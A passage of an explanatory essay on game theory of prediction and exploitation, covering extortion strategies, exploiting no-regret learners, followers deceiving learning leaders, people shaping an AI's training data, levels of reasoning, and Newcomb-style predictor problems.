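The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, as the theory predicts. But the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones, because people cooperated with them in 67.7% of rounds, compared with 34.2% for the extortionate programs. The gap in cooperation widened with experience. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, cooperation rose from 53.0% to 76.0% with the generous programs, but only from 30.3% to 39.7% with the extortionate ones, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the subjects facing extortion never cooperated.

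The programs' settings and the subjects' earnings imply that mutual cooperation paid €0.30 per round and mutual defection €0.10. At those rates, the strong extorter would have earned about €0.37 per round from someone who always cooperated, nearly twice what it actually earned.

Resistance cost the subjects money too. When someone cooperated 10% less often with the strong extorter, the program lost 2.9 cents per round and the subject lost 1.1 cents. Resisting couldn't get anyone a better deal, because the program never changed its strategy, but the subjects didn't know that. Slow learning doesn't explain the resistance well, since the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. Hilbe and colleagues think a wish for fair outcomes was an important reason, and more than half of the subjects said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. Some may also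 have been bargaining in the hope that their opponent would give way. The experiment can't separate these motives.

A later experiment suggests that bargaining played some part. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that people who knew they were playing a computer, and who played for long enough, ended up cooperating about equally with extortionate and generous programs. Extortion then earned more, and over half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. This would be expected if people stop holding out against an opponent they can't influence. But they also had time to learn, so knowing they were playing a computer may not fully explain the result.

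People also try extortion themselves. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that it succeeds only in games where extortion is part of an equilibrium. In other games, attempts just ended cooperation. Having more power than one's partner makes extortion easier. In one treatment in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of the more powerful players extorted their partners. They earned 27.1 cents on average and their partners earned 16.1 cents, while the 16 more powerful players who didn't extort earned 22.1 cents. The players chose whether to extort, so some of the difference between extorters and non-extorters may come from who their partners were.

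### Learning without regret

An extorter has to guess how his opponent adapts. If she uses a standard learning algorithm, he may know much more, because many of these algorithms come with a mathematical guarantee about regret. Suppose she has played T rounds. Let i(t) be the action she took in round t, and r(i, t) what action i would have earned her in that round. Then

regret = the largest value, over all actions i, of Σ [r(i, t) − r(i(t), t)].

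A learner's regret over T rounds is how much more she would have earned by playing the same action in every round, if she had picked the best one. She is "no-regret" if her expected regret grows more slowly than T, so that her average expected regret per round approaches zero.

Swap regret is a stricter measure. It lets her look back and replace each action with a different one, for example by playing Right whenever she played Left, and Left whenever she played Middle. If π is a rule that names a replacement for each action, then

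swap regret = the largest value, over all rules π, of Σ [r(π(i(t)), t) − r(i(t), t)].

Both measures hold the other player's moves fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting would then have earned more in every round, so a no-regret learner ends up defecting nearly all the time. Against an extorter with k = 3, she therefore averages 1 instead of the 1.91 she could have earned. He can't extort anything from her, but only because her measure of success leaves out how her cooperation affects his later moves.

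Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, work out what an opponent, whom they call the optimiser, can get from a no-regret learner. They first show that the optimiser can always secure an average payoff arbitrarily close to his Stackelberg value, the payoff from his best commitment. The proof assumes that none of the learner's actions has an alternative that always does at least as well.

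In the earlier Stackelberg game, for example, the leader earned 3.49 by committing to Up 49% of the time. Against a no-regret learner, he can play that mixture in every round. Right then earns her an average of 0.02 more than Left, so she can play Left in only a vanishing share of rounds without building up regret. He doesn't have to announce the mixture or bind himself to it, because she adapts to his past play.

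### Getting more than the Stackelberg value

Against some learners, the optimiser can do better by changing his play over time. Deng and colleagues show this with the following game, where 0.01 stands in for a very small number and the optimiser's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

He wants to play Bottom while she plays Right. But if he commits to Bottom more than half the time, her best response is Middle, and he loses 2. If he commits to Bottom half the time or less, he gets at most 0, so his Stackelberg value is 0.

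Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and in each round she plays the action that would have earned her the most in total over the previous rounds. He plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the rest.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Middle | Total for Right | What she plays next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 510 | −5 | −490 | 0 | Right |
| 750 | −245 | −250 | 0 | Right |
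| 990 | −485 | −10 | 0 | Right |

In the first half, Left builds up a small lead in total payoff and Middle falls far behind. When he switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within a few rounds. Middle is now her best response, but its total takes the whole second half to recover, so in the meantime she plays Right and he earns 2 per round. Over the whole game he averages about 0.99, compared with 0 from his best commitment.

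She ends up with a total of about 0, and no single action would have earned her more, so she has almost no regret. But in each of the roughly 495 rounds in which she played Right, Middle would have earned her 1 more, so her swap regret is about 495.

The same trick works against any "mean-based" learner, one that rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is clearly behind. Deng and colleagues list several popular algorithms of this kind, including Multiplicative Weights and versions of EXP3. The optimiser can predict such a learner's next move from her running totals, and his own moves change those totals, so he can steer her through a sequence of states. Deng and colleagues leave open how to compute the best sequence in general.

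He can't do this to a learner with no swap regret. In the rounds where she played Right, his moves form some mixture of Top and Bottom, and Right must be close to a best response to that mixture, or she would have swap regret. The same is true of her other actions. Each group of rounds therefore looks like a commitment followed by a best response, and no commitment earns him more than his Stackelberg value. A learner with no ordinary regret has the same protection, even if she has swap regret, in games where the two payoffs always add up to the same amount and in games where she has only two actions.

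*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows conversely that for any learning algorithm without low swap regret, there is some game in which an optimiser can beat his Stackelberg value by a lasting margin.

A responder with low swap regret is still a follower. If a proposer offers her $1 out of $10 in every round, she learns to accept it, as an offer-by-offer agent would. The theorem guarantees only that he can't do better by varying his play.

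Later work limits these results in other ways. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the optimiser's extra profit may take a very long time to disappear. It also cites 2025 work by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showing that low swap regret isn't enough in games where players have private information or move in several stages. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the optimiser gets less than his Stackelberg value, though he can still secure a version of it that assumes the learners coordinate their responses.

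The optimiser also has to find his best commitment, which is hard if he doesn't know the learner's payoffs. According to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), in some games the number of rounds he needs grows exponentially with the number of actions if she is a mean-based learner, the type that is easier to exploit, but only polynomially if she has no swap regret.

### Pretending to have other payoffs

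A leader who has to learn a follower's payoffs from the follower's responses depends on those responses being honest. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies followers who consistently respond as if they had someone else's payoffs.

Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, give a small example. A defender has one guard for two targets, A and B, and loses 1 if an attack succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing if the target she attacks is guarded. If the defender knew these payoffs, he would guard A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The attacker would then gain 0.75 on average from either target. Assuming she breaks ties in his favour, she would attack A, and he would lose 0.25 on average.

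But he doesn't know her payoffs, so he tries different schedules and watches what she attacks. Suppose she acts as if A were also worth only 1 to her. When he guards A 60% of the time and B 40%, she attacks B, although attacking A would earn her twice as much on average. He concludes that she values the targets equally and settles on guarding each half the time. She then attacks A and earns 1.5 on average, twice what she would have earned by acting on her true payoffs from the start, while his average loss doubles to 0.5.

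Each misleading attack on B lowers her payoff by 0.6 on average, and the deception then earns her an extra 0.75 in every later round. Gan and colleagues leave out losses during the learning phase because they expect that phase to be short compared with what follows.

Guarding each target half the time is also the defender's maximin strategy, which gives him the highest payoff he can guarantee whatever the attacker does. He could have worked it out without watching her. Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, an attacker who can imitate any payoffs can always do best by leading the defender to a maximin strategy, in which case he gains nothing by trying to learn about her.

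### What a follower can make a leader believe

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, extend the analysis to all Stackelberg games with finitely many actions. A follower can induce an outcome, consisting of the leader's mixed strategy and the follower's response, exactly when it gives the leader at least his maximin payoff.

She can't induce an outcome that pays him less than M, because he would switch to his maximin strategy. To induce one that pays him M or more, she could give the desired response to the desired mixture and answer every other mixture with whatever is worst for him. No other mixture would then pay him more than M. But there may be no payoffs that would produce this pattern of responses, in which case he could detect the lie. Birmpas and colleagues prove that there is always a set of false payoffs that leads him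 to the same outcome, and they give an efficient method for finding one.

The follower can therefore choose the outcome almost as if she were the leader. For each of her responses, she finds the leader's mixture that gives her the highest payoff while giving him at least M, then picks the best of these outcomes. In the earlier game with Up and Down, M is 2, because playing Up guarantees him that much. The follower there could raise her payoff from 0.5 to 1 by playing Right only if he committed fully to Down. Now she can get the same payoff just by behaving as though Left always gave her 1.

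The gain from deception can be very large. In one of Birmpas and colleagues' examples, the leader gets 1 if he plays Up and the follower plays Left, and nothing otherwise. Left gives her 1 if he plays Down and nothing if he plays Up, while Right always gives her a fixed amount, say 0.1. He wants to play Up as often as he can while she still plays Left. If he knows her payoffs, he plays Up 90% of the time, and she gets 0.1. If she convinces him that Right gives her 0.99, he plays Up only 1% of the time, and she gets 0.99.

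In the ten-dollar game, M is zero because a responder who refuses every offer leaves the proposer with nothing. The responder can therefore get him to make any offer that leaves him some money, including $9, if he has no other information about her and believes what her refusals suggest.

A follower's deception can help the leader too. Gan, Xu and their co-authors describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the leader commits first. He expects the follower to defect, so he defects too, and both lose 2. If the follower pretends to value mutual cooperation highly, the leader commits to cooperating. The follower then has to cooperate to keep up the pretence, and both lose only 1.

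### How the leader can protect himself

The defender in the guard example goes wrong because he always plays the best response to what he has learned. Suppose he instead guarded A 50% of the time and B only 49% after concluding that the attacker values both targets equally. An attacker who really valued them equally would then attack B. To keep up her pretence, a deceptive attacker would also have to attack B, which would earn her 0.51, less than the 0.75 she would get by being honest.

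This adjustment deals with only one lie. She could instead claim that A is worth 2 to her. He would then guard A two thirds of the time, and she would earn 1 by attacking it. He needs a policy that fixes what he will do for every set of payoffs she might imitate, and he has to choose it with her incentives in mind. He also has to rely on her to keep acting as if the payoffs she imitates were her own. Gan and colleagues assume that she does, because a sudden change would reveal the deception.

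The paper that introduced imitative deception, by Gan and colleagues, illustrates such a policy with a ranger who can patrol one of two areas. The ranger earns 1 for stopping a poacher in area 1 and 0.99 for stopping one in area 2, and loses 1 if the poacher succeeds. A stopped poacher loses 1. Half the poachers are type A, who gain 3 if they succeed in area 1 and 1/3 if they succeed in area 2. The other half are type B, who gain 1 if they succeed in either area.

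If the ranger trusts what he observes, he patrols area 1 three quarters of the time against type A and half the time against type B. A type A poacher then averages 0 if he behaves honestly, but 1 if he imitates type B and goes to area 1. Every poacher therefore behaves like type B, and the ranger averages 0.

He can prevent this by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time whenever a poacher behaves like type B. Real type B poachers then go to area 2, and he loses about 0.005 on average. A type A poacher who imitates them must also go to area 2, where she loses about 1/3 on average, so she prefers to be honest. Overall the ranger averages about 0.25. If he had to use the same patrol for everyone, he would again average 0.

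Finding the best policy is much harder than finding the best commitment against a known follower. Even coming close to the best policy is NP-hard in general Stackelberg games. The problem becomes easier if the leader may randomize his strategy for each type and requires that every type do best by being honest. Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for security games with a finite list of possible attackers.

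There is also a rule of thumb for when the list is infinite or unknown. The defender plays the best commitment against the payoffs he has observed, but when several targets are equally good for an attacker with those payoffs, he chooses at random which one to steer her towards. This makes no difference to an honest attacker, who values those targets equally, but it matters to a deceiver, whose profit depends on attacking a particular one.

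In their simulations with randomly generated attackers, ignoring deception usually reduced the defender's payoff very little. The loss was much larger when the possible types included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because the other types could then benefit from imitating that attacker. The best policy recovered most of that loss, and the rule of thumb usually recovered some of it. Birmpas and colleagues think that computing the best policy will be very difficult when the follower can imitate any payoffs.

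### People who know an AI is learning from them

People change their behaviour when they know it will train a predictor. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which participants accepted or rejected ultimatum game offers from other people or from an AI. The researchers told some participants that their answers would train an AI to make offers.

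According to WashU Arts & Sciences, part of the researchers' university, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and involved sums of $1 to $6. Participants who thought they were training an AI were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They kept doing so after the researchers told them their answers no longer trained anything.

This resembles the earlier experiment in which responders set higher thresholds when future proposers could see their record. An AI that learns from such answers will overestimate the minimum people accept in ordinary games, and will make higher offers. A responder could profit from this if the AI learned mainly from her. If she refuses $3 once and the AI then offers her $4 instead of $3 in later games, she recovers the lost $3 after three of them. But if the AI pools the answers of 1,000 people, her refusal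 changes its estimate of the acceptance rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, so she has almost no financial reason to refuse.

Self-interest therefore seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool) had already used the ultimatum game to examine whether people train an AI in this way when they don't benefit from it. Their 2025 follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, used three more experiments to investigate whether the change is intuitive and driven by social norms, or deliberate and aimed at personal gain.

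The behaviour outlasted the training, which also counts against a purely strategic motive, because someone who rejected low offers only to influence the AI would have gone back to accepting them. It also makes the training data less misleading than deliberate deception would. If people who raise their thresholds while training an AI keep them raised afterwards, the AI's model of them will be roughly right, though it will still be wrong about people who never took part.

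## Levels of prediction: modelling a player who models you

If someone refuses a low offer because she wants to influence an AI that is learning from her, she is modelling how the AI models people. The AI's designers could allow for this by giving less weight to refusals from people who knew they were training it. If she expected that, she might refuse more often to compensate. At each step, one side's model includes one more level of the other's.

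### Guessing two thirds of the average

Game theorists number these levels from 0. A level-0 player doesn't model anyone and follows a fixed rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player plays a best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays a best response to level 1, and in general a level-k player plays a best response to level k − 1.

In the standard illustration, each person in a group writes down a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. If level-0 players choose at random, they average 50, so a level-1 player writes 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to write 33.3 and so writes 22.2. In a group large enough that one guess hardly moves the average, level k writes 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. As k rises, this shrinks towards 0, the game's only equilibrium.

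People stop well before that. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people play the game, and most seemed to reason at about level 1 or 2.

A level-3 player assumes that everyone else is at level 2, which is odd if most people aren't. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) assume instead that a player who thinks k steps ahead expects the others to be a mixture of players who think 0 to k − 1 steps ahead. The model has only one parameter, the average number of steps, and a value of 1.5 fits the data from many games. The table uses that average and the model's Poisson distribution of steps.

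| Steps | Share of players | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

If a large group has these shares and its members make the guesses in the last column, the average is about 33.5 and the winning number is about 22.3. Someone who reasons to level 4 and writes 9.9 does worse than someone who stops at level 2. Thinking further helps a player only if she also has a realistic idea of how far other people think.

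*Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) reports that models of this kind often predict people's first attempts at a game better than equilibrium does. Such models also cast doubt on how often a leader can expect to get his full advantage. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game* (Carvalho and Santos-Pinto, 2013) considers two competing firms that can each commit to a production level early or wait. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one firm commits to producing a lot and the other cuts back. The model rules out this outcome when the average number of thinking steps is realistic. Instead, either the firms produce what they would have chosen simultaneously, or the first mover commits to an amount between that and the Stackelberg leader's. A likely reason is that a large commitment is profitable only if the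 rival cuts back, and a rival who thinks few steps ahead may not.

### Depth and breadth

The same levels apply to the ultimatum game. A responder who always refuses less than $3 is at level 0, and a proposer who learns this and offers $3 is at level 1. A responder at level 2 knows that the proposer will offer whatever minimum she sets, so she sets it at $9.

Levels measure a model's depth (how many models are nested inside it), not its breadth (how many situations it covers). Suppose a proposer reasons through five levels of what the responder expects him to expect and concludes that she will accept $3. However good his reasoning, it gives him r(3) but not r(2), so he still doesn't know whether he could offer less. The strategy method would give him r(2), but no information about what she thinks of him.

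The difference between breadth and depth of prediction doesn't show in the guessing game, because each player makes one choice and never responds to anything. A predictor who sets terms needs breadth, and he also needs depth if the agent's answers depend on what she believes about him.

### Metagames

In work published in 1966 and 1971, the game theorist Nigel Howard studied games in which players choose policies that respond to each other's policies. He called these metagames.

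This example uses the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the discussion of extortion. In the first-level metagame, he still chooses whether to cooperate, but she chooses one of four functions that map his choice to hers. His payoff is listed first.

| Her policy | He cooperates | He defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| Always defect | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Match him | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
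| Do the opposite | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |

If she matches him, his best response is to cooperate. But if he cooperates, she does better by always defecting, which gives her 5 instead of 3. In the only equilibrium, he defects and she always defects.

In the second-level metagame, he chooses a function of her function. His policy specifies whether he cooperates with each of her four policies, so he has 2⁴ = 16 policies of his own. Suppose he cooperates only if her policy is to match him. She then gets 3 by matching him. If she always defected, he would defect too and she would get 1, and either of her other policies would get her 0. He also has no reason to change his policy, because defecting against someone who matches him would get him 1 instead of 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium at the second level, but mutual defection is still one too.

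Adding more levels of prediction can't produce a third outcome. Each player can guarantee a payoff of at least 1 by defecting regardless of what the other does, so neither player gets 0 in any equilibrium.

Critics objected that metagames don't solve the original problem. However a player persuades the other to cooperate, he still has to choose his own move, and he gets 5 by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the argument for defecting requires only that each player knows their own payoffs. It doesn't depend on what the players think about each other, so adding more levels of thought can't undermine it.

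Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, calls his solution descriptive, not normative. On that reading, it identifies outcomes that could be stable among players who predict each other, but doesn't advise anyone to cooperate. According to J. V. Howard (1988, no relation), the psychologist Anatol Rapoport came to support the metagame solution, having earlier suggested that two similar, rational players would have to choose alike.

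The objection is correct for two people who choose separately and can't see or predict each other. But in the second-level metagame, he knows her policy before he chooses, and she knows his choice before she acts. He can't defect and still expect her to cooperate, because her policy is to match him. A predictor who reads an agent's policy and then sets terms is in the same position as he is.

### Agents with beliefs about beliefs

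A metagame assumes that players know each other's policies, but usually they have to infer them. Computer scientists have a standard model of an agent that does this, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can't see the true state of its surroundings. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation, and chooses the action with the best expected long-run result.

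*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) to settings with several agents. In these interactive POMDPs, the state includes models of the other agents, and those models can include the other agents' beliefs. An agent can then have beliefs about what others believe about it, and so on. Because this nesting can go on forever, a computer can calculate closer and closer approximations of the best plan, but never the exact plan.

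In practice, designers cut the nesting off at some depth. An agent can then model only shallower agents, so it can't represent an opponent who is modelling it at its own depth or beyond.

### What each extra order is worth

In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) tested how much players gain from reasoning more deeply about their opponents. They had simulated players compete repeatedly in rock, paper, scissors and three other zero-sum games. The players differed in their "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others believe and want. A zero-order player has no theory of mind and expects its opponent to keep playing as she has recently. A first-order player considers that its opponent may be predicting it in this way, and a second-order player considers that its opponent may be a first-order player.

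Suppose both players have just played rock and remember nothing earlier.

| Order | What it expects her to play | What it plays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Rock | Paper |
| First | Paper | Scissors |
| Second | Scissors | Rock |
| Third | Rock | Paper |

The simulated players can switch between orders of theory of mind. Each has a confidence c in every order it can use, and a learning speed λ between 0 and 1. When an order predicts the opponent's move correctly and no lower order does, c for that order rises to (1 − λ)c + λ. When it predicts wrongly, c falls to (1 − λ)c. A second-order player whose first-order predictions keep coming true will therefore start to act like a first-order player.

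The second column of results is for Limited Bidding, in which both players have tokens numbered 1 to 5. In each of five rounds, each player bids one token, and the higher token wins.

| Match | Rock, paper, scissors | Limited Bidding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First order against zero order | Deeper player ahead if its learning speed is above 0.1 | Deeper player ahead if its learning speed is above 0.08 |
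| Second against first | Deeper player ahead, by slightly less | Deeper player ahead if its learning speed is above 0.12 |
| Third against second | Deeper player usually ahead, by a small margin | Deeper player barely ahead |
| Fourth against third | Faster learner ahead | No advantage, and mostly ties |

Rock, paper, scissors has only three moves, so third-order reasoning often leads to the same move as zero-order reasoning, as in the example. To test whether this was why the third order adds so little, de Weerd and colleagues also used a version with five moves, each of which beats exactly one other. Third-order players still beat second-order players only narrowly.

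Their explanation is that the shallower player becomes hard to predict when she can't predict her opponent. Against a third-order opponent, a second-order player's predictions all fail, so she loses confidence in them and falls back to zero-order play. When her opponent adjusts to exploit this, his play becomes simple enough for her to predict again, and she moves back up. Her constant changes of strategy make her hard for him to model, although she isn't trying to confuse him.

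Any player in these games can guarantee an average score of zero by choosing at random, so deeper reasoning helps only against opponents who don't. De Weerd and colleagues suggest that a shallow player could also protect herself by sometimes choosing actions that look slightly worse. In rock, paper, scissors, remembering more of the opponent's past moves seemed to help more than theory of mind did. Deeper reasoning can even hinder players who share a goal. *Higher-order Theory of Mind in the Tacit Communication Game* (2015) simulates pairs trying to set up a way of communicating, and some pairs cooperated better when they reasoned at lower orders.

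### Deceiving a shallower player

In games that aren't purely competitive, a deeper player can shape a shallower player's beliefs as well as predict her choices. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from a 2023 paper by some of the same researchers, in which a buyer pretends to be interested in an item he doesn't want. The seller draws the wrong conclusion about his tastes and offers him the item he does want at a lower price.

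Their main example is an ultimatum game that the same two players repeat for 12 rounds. In each round, the sender offers the receiver some share of 1 unit of money, in steps of 0.1. The receiver knows of three kinds of sender, all of which follow simple rules. One offers a random amount every time. The other two start close to zero and raise their offers when she refuses, but one insists on keeping at least 0.1 and the other at least 0.5.

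She uses Bayes' rule to infer which kind of sender she is facing. If the sender responds to refusals, she refuses low offers until he stops raising them. If his offers are random, refusing one can't affect later ones, so she accepts whatever he offers.

A sender who can simulate all this pretends to be random. He opens with a fairly high offer, which the two responsive kinds would almost never make. Once the receiver is convinced he is random, he cuts his offers sharply, and she keeps accepting them. Depending on how much he insists on keeping, he ends up with 40% to 70% more than she expects.

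Suppose he offers 0.5 once and then 0.1 eleven times. A random sender is just as likely to produce that sequence as any other sequence of 12 offers, so she never rejects the idea that he is random. She compares only the kinds of sender she knows about, which don't include his.

### Noticing that no model fits

She can still notice that something is wrong. A random sender would give her an average of 6 units over the 12 rounds, but in this example she gets only 1.6. The chance of getting so little from a random sender is about 1 in 100,000.

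Alon and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm. After every round, the receiver does the following for each kind of sender she can model:

1. She simulates many games against that kind of sender, using her own policy.
2. She checks whether the real offers look typical of it. If a sender's offers don't depend on what happened earlier, she can compare how often each amount has come up with how often it should. Otherwise she compresses the real and simulated sequences with gzip, a common file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress well, so a sender who keeps offering 0.1 stands out from a random one.
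3. She checks whether her total earnings fall within the range that the simulations produced.
4. She rules that kind of sender out for the rest of the game if either check fails.

As long as at least one kind remains, she plays as before. When none remains, she concludes that she is facing someone she can't model, stops relying on her beliefs about him, and refuses every offer from then on.

Refusing everything also costs the receiver money, so it helps her only by deterring the deceptive sender. He can simulate her checks as well as her beliefs, so he knows what will trigger the checks. To avoid triggering them, he has to vary his offers and let her earn roughly what she would have earned from a random sender. With one pair of settings for the two checks, this reduced the ratio of his earnings to hers by more than 40%. The sender who insists on keeping half took part only when the checks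 were lenient.

Deterrence works here because he predicts her so well. A truly random sender doesn't foresee the alarm and can't change his behaviour to avoid it, so she only loses money if strict checks flag him by mistake. A false alarm after the fourth round would lose her about 4 of the 6 units she could have expected. Against the deceptive sender who insists on keeping only 0.1, some settings cut her earnings by more than half compared with no checks. No single setting was best against every sender. The method makes outcomes more equal but doesn't reliably make her richer, and a deceiver who knows the checks can look for the most profitable pattern that passes them.

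### Bluff and counter-bluff

A second game shows several levels of prediction in turn. One of two payoff tables applies for all 12 rounds. He picks the row, she picks the column, and she pays him the amount in the cell where they meet.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First table, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| First table, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Second table, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Second table, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

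Only he knows which table applies, and neither sees any payoffs until the end. Suppose it is the first. If he assumes that she picks columns at random, he plays Top, which would earn him 2 on average instead of 2/3. She infers from this that the first table applies and plays Middle, so he gets 0.

If he can model her inference, he plays Bottom first. She concludes that the second table applies, so she plays Left and loses 4 in a round where she expected to lose nothing. But if she can model this bluff, she knows that the first table applies and plays Right, and she wins 2 from him each time he plays Bottom.

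At that point he is the shallower player, and he keeps bluffing because he attributes her odd choices to chance. With the same kind of check as the receiver in the ultimatum game, he notices that no opponent he can model would keep playing Right. He then switches to Top, the row with the best worst case. Her best response is Middle, and both get 0. He can't work out what she is doing, but in a zero-sum game a safe strategy limits his losses whatever she is thinking.

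### Does one more level always win?

In the bluffing game, the player with the deeper model wins until the other notices and plays safe. But some games have no safe strategy worth playing, and a deeper model doesn't help if the best response to what it predicts is to give in. If a responder's threshold is fixed at $9, the proposer's best offer is $9, however well he understands why she refuses less. The program in the demand game is in the same position as the proposer.

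In blackmail, either side can be the one who gives in. Suppose that if the victim pays, she loses 10 and the blackmailer gains 20. If he threatens her and she refuses, he carries out the threat, and she loses 100 and he loses 1. Each might respond to the other's rule or ignore it.

| | She refuses only if that would stop him | She always refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He threatens only people who would pay | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
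| He threatens everyone | 20, −10 | −1, −100 |

If he threatens only people who would pay, her deeper model protects her, because she can read that rule and refuse, and he then leaves her alone. If he threatens everyone, she can read that rule too, but she learns only that refusing would lose her 100, so she pays. She does so whether he is too simple to respond to her or foresaw her reasoning and chose to ignore her refusals for that reason.

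If she always refuses, he does best to threaten only people who would pay, so he does not threaten her. The table therefore has two equilibria, one in which she ignores his rule and he adapts, and one in which he ignores hers and she adapts. As in Chicken, each wants the other to adapt.

The payoffs can still favour one side, and with these numbers the blackmailer can be stubborn more easily than his victim can. As in Counterfactual Blackmail, always refusing is the better policy for her only if few enough blackmailers would threaten her anyway. Here the limit is 10%, because she loses ten times as much from a threat if she refuses as if she pays. For him, threatening everyone is profitable if more than 1 victim in 21 pays, because he loses so little when a threat fails.

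Adding a level on either side doesn't settle which equilibrium they reach. He could respond to how she responds to his rule, and she could do the same. If each were a program that had to finish simulating the other before choosing, neither would ever choose.

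## What limited computing power and self-reference do to prediction

Two programs that each wait for the other to finish are an extreme case. More often, one side can compute longer than the other or prove things the other can't. Extra computing power helps an agent who wants to make the prediction false, but in Newcomb's problem it can cost her nearly a million dollars.

### An agent who does the opposite

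Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes an agent who cares more about falsifying any prediction of her choice than about getting her best option instead of her worst. She knows what information the predictor has about her and can work out everything it implies before she has to choose.

If his information implied that she would choose option A, she would work this out and choose something else. His information must therefore imply a false prediction or none at all. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help him, because she calculates it herself. He also can't work out a prediction and then reverse it, because the reversed prediction would be his real one and she would calculate that too.

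She could also choose at random. With n options, that surprises him with probability (n − 1)/n. Calculating his prediction and avoiding it surprises him every time, so if a surprise is worth u to her, the calculation gains her an average of u/n over choosing at random. This gain is half of u with two options and becomes very small when there are many.

Logicians call this kind of reasoning a diagonal argument. Suppose a program P could read the source code of any program that outputs 1 or 2, and always return the correct output. Someone could then write a program D that does the following:

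1. Run P on D's own source code.
2. If P returns 1, output 2. If P returns 2, output 1.

Whatever P returns about D is wrong, so P can't exist. Any real predictor must either make a mistake about D or never give an answer.

But D is unpredictable only for P. D has to finish running P before it can output anything, so it takes longer than P. A different predictor with enough time to run D to the end would predict its output correctly.

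Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, object that Scriven assumes the predictor and the agent can both do enough calculation to finish. But how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. For example, suppose that each has to reproduce the other's whole calculation and then add one step. If the predictor can do *p* steps and the agent can do *a* steps, the predictor needs *p* ≥ *a* + 1 and the agent needs *a* ≥ *p* + 1, which cannot both be true.

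| | She finishes | She doesn't finish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He finishes | Impossible | He predicts her correctly |
| He doesn't finish | He can only guess, and she evades him | Both can only guess |

For every predictor there could be an agent who evades him, and for every agent there could be a predictor who succeeds. But Scriven needs a single agent who evades every possible predictor. He could suppose that she can calculate for as long as she likes, but Lewis and Richardson reply that a predictor could then do the same. If the two met, neither would ever finish, and Lewis and Richardson don't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

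Their reply works only if she has to calculate the prediction. If he has to announce it, she can defy it with almost no computing power. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that if she would go along with whichever prediction she hears, he can decide what she does by choosing which one to announce.

### Agent simulates predictor

The predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards an agent for being someone who will take one box, so she has no reason to defy him. But being able to calculate his prediction can still make her lose. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes the decision theorist Gary Drescher's description of this problem. The agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT) and has enough computing power to fully simulate the predictor. The predictor can't simulate her, but he knows which decision theory she follows and how much computing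 power she has.

The agent simulates the predictor and finds out whether he fills the opaque box. She then treats its contents as fixed, whatever she does. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so she takes both. The predictor can foresee this without repeating her calculations, because she will take both boxes whichever result she finds. He therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and she gets $1,000.

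If he had filled the box, she would have exploited him and left with $1,001,000. But he fills it only for agents he expects to take one box, and he knows that an agent who looks up his prediction in this way won't.

If she calculates his move before settling on her own, she becomes the follower instead of the leader. UDT doesn't prevent this, because she calculates the prediction instead of observing it. It didn't help the program in the demand game for the same reason.

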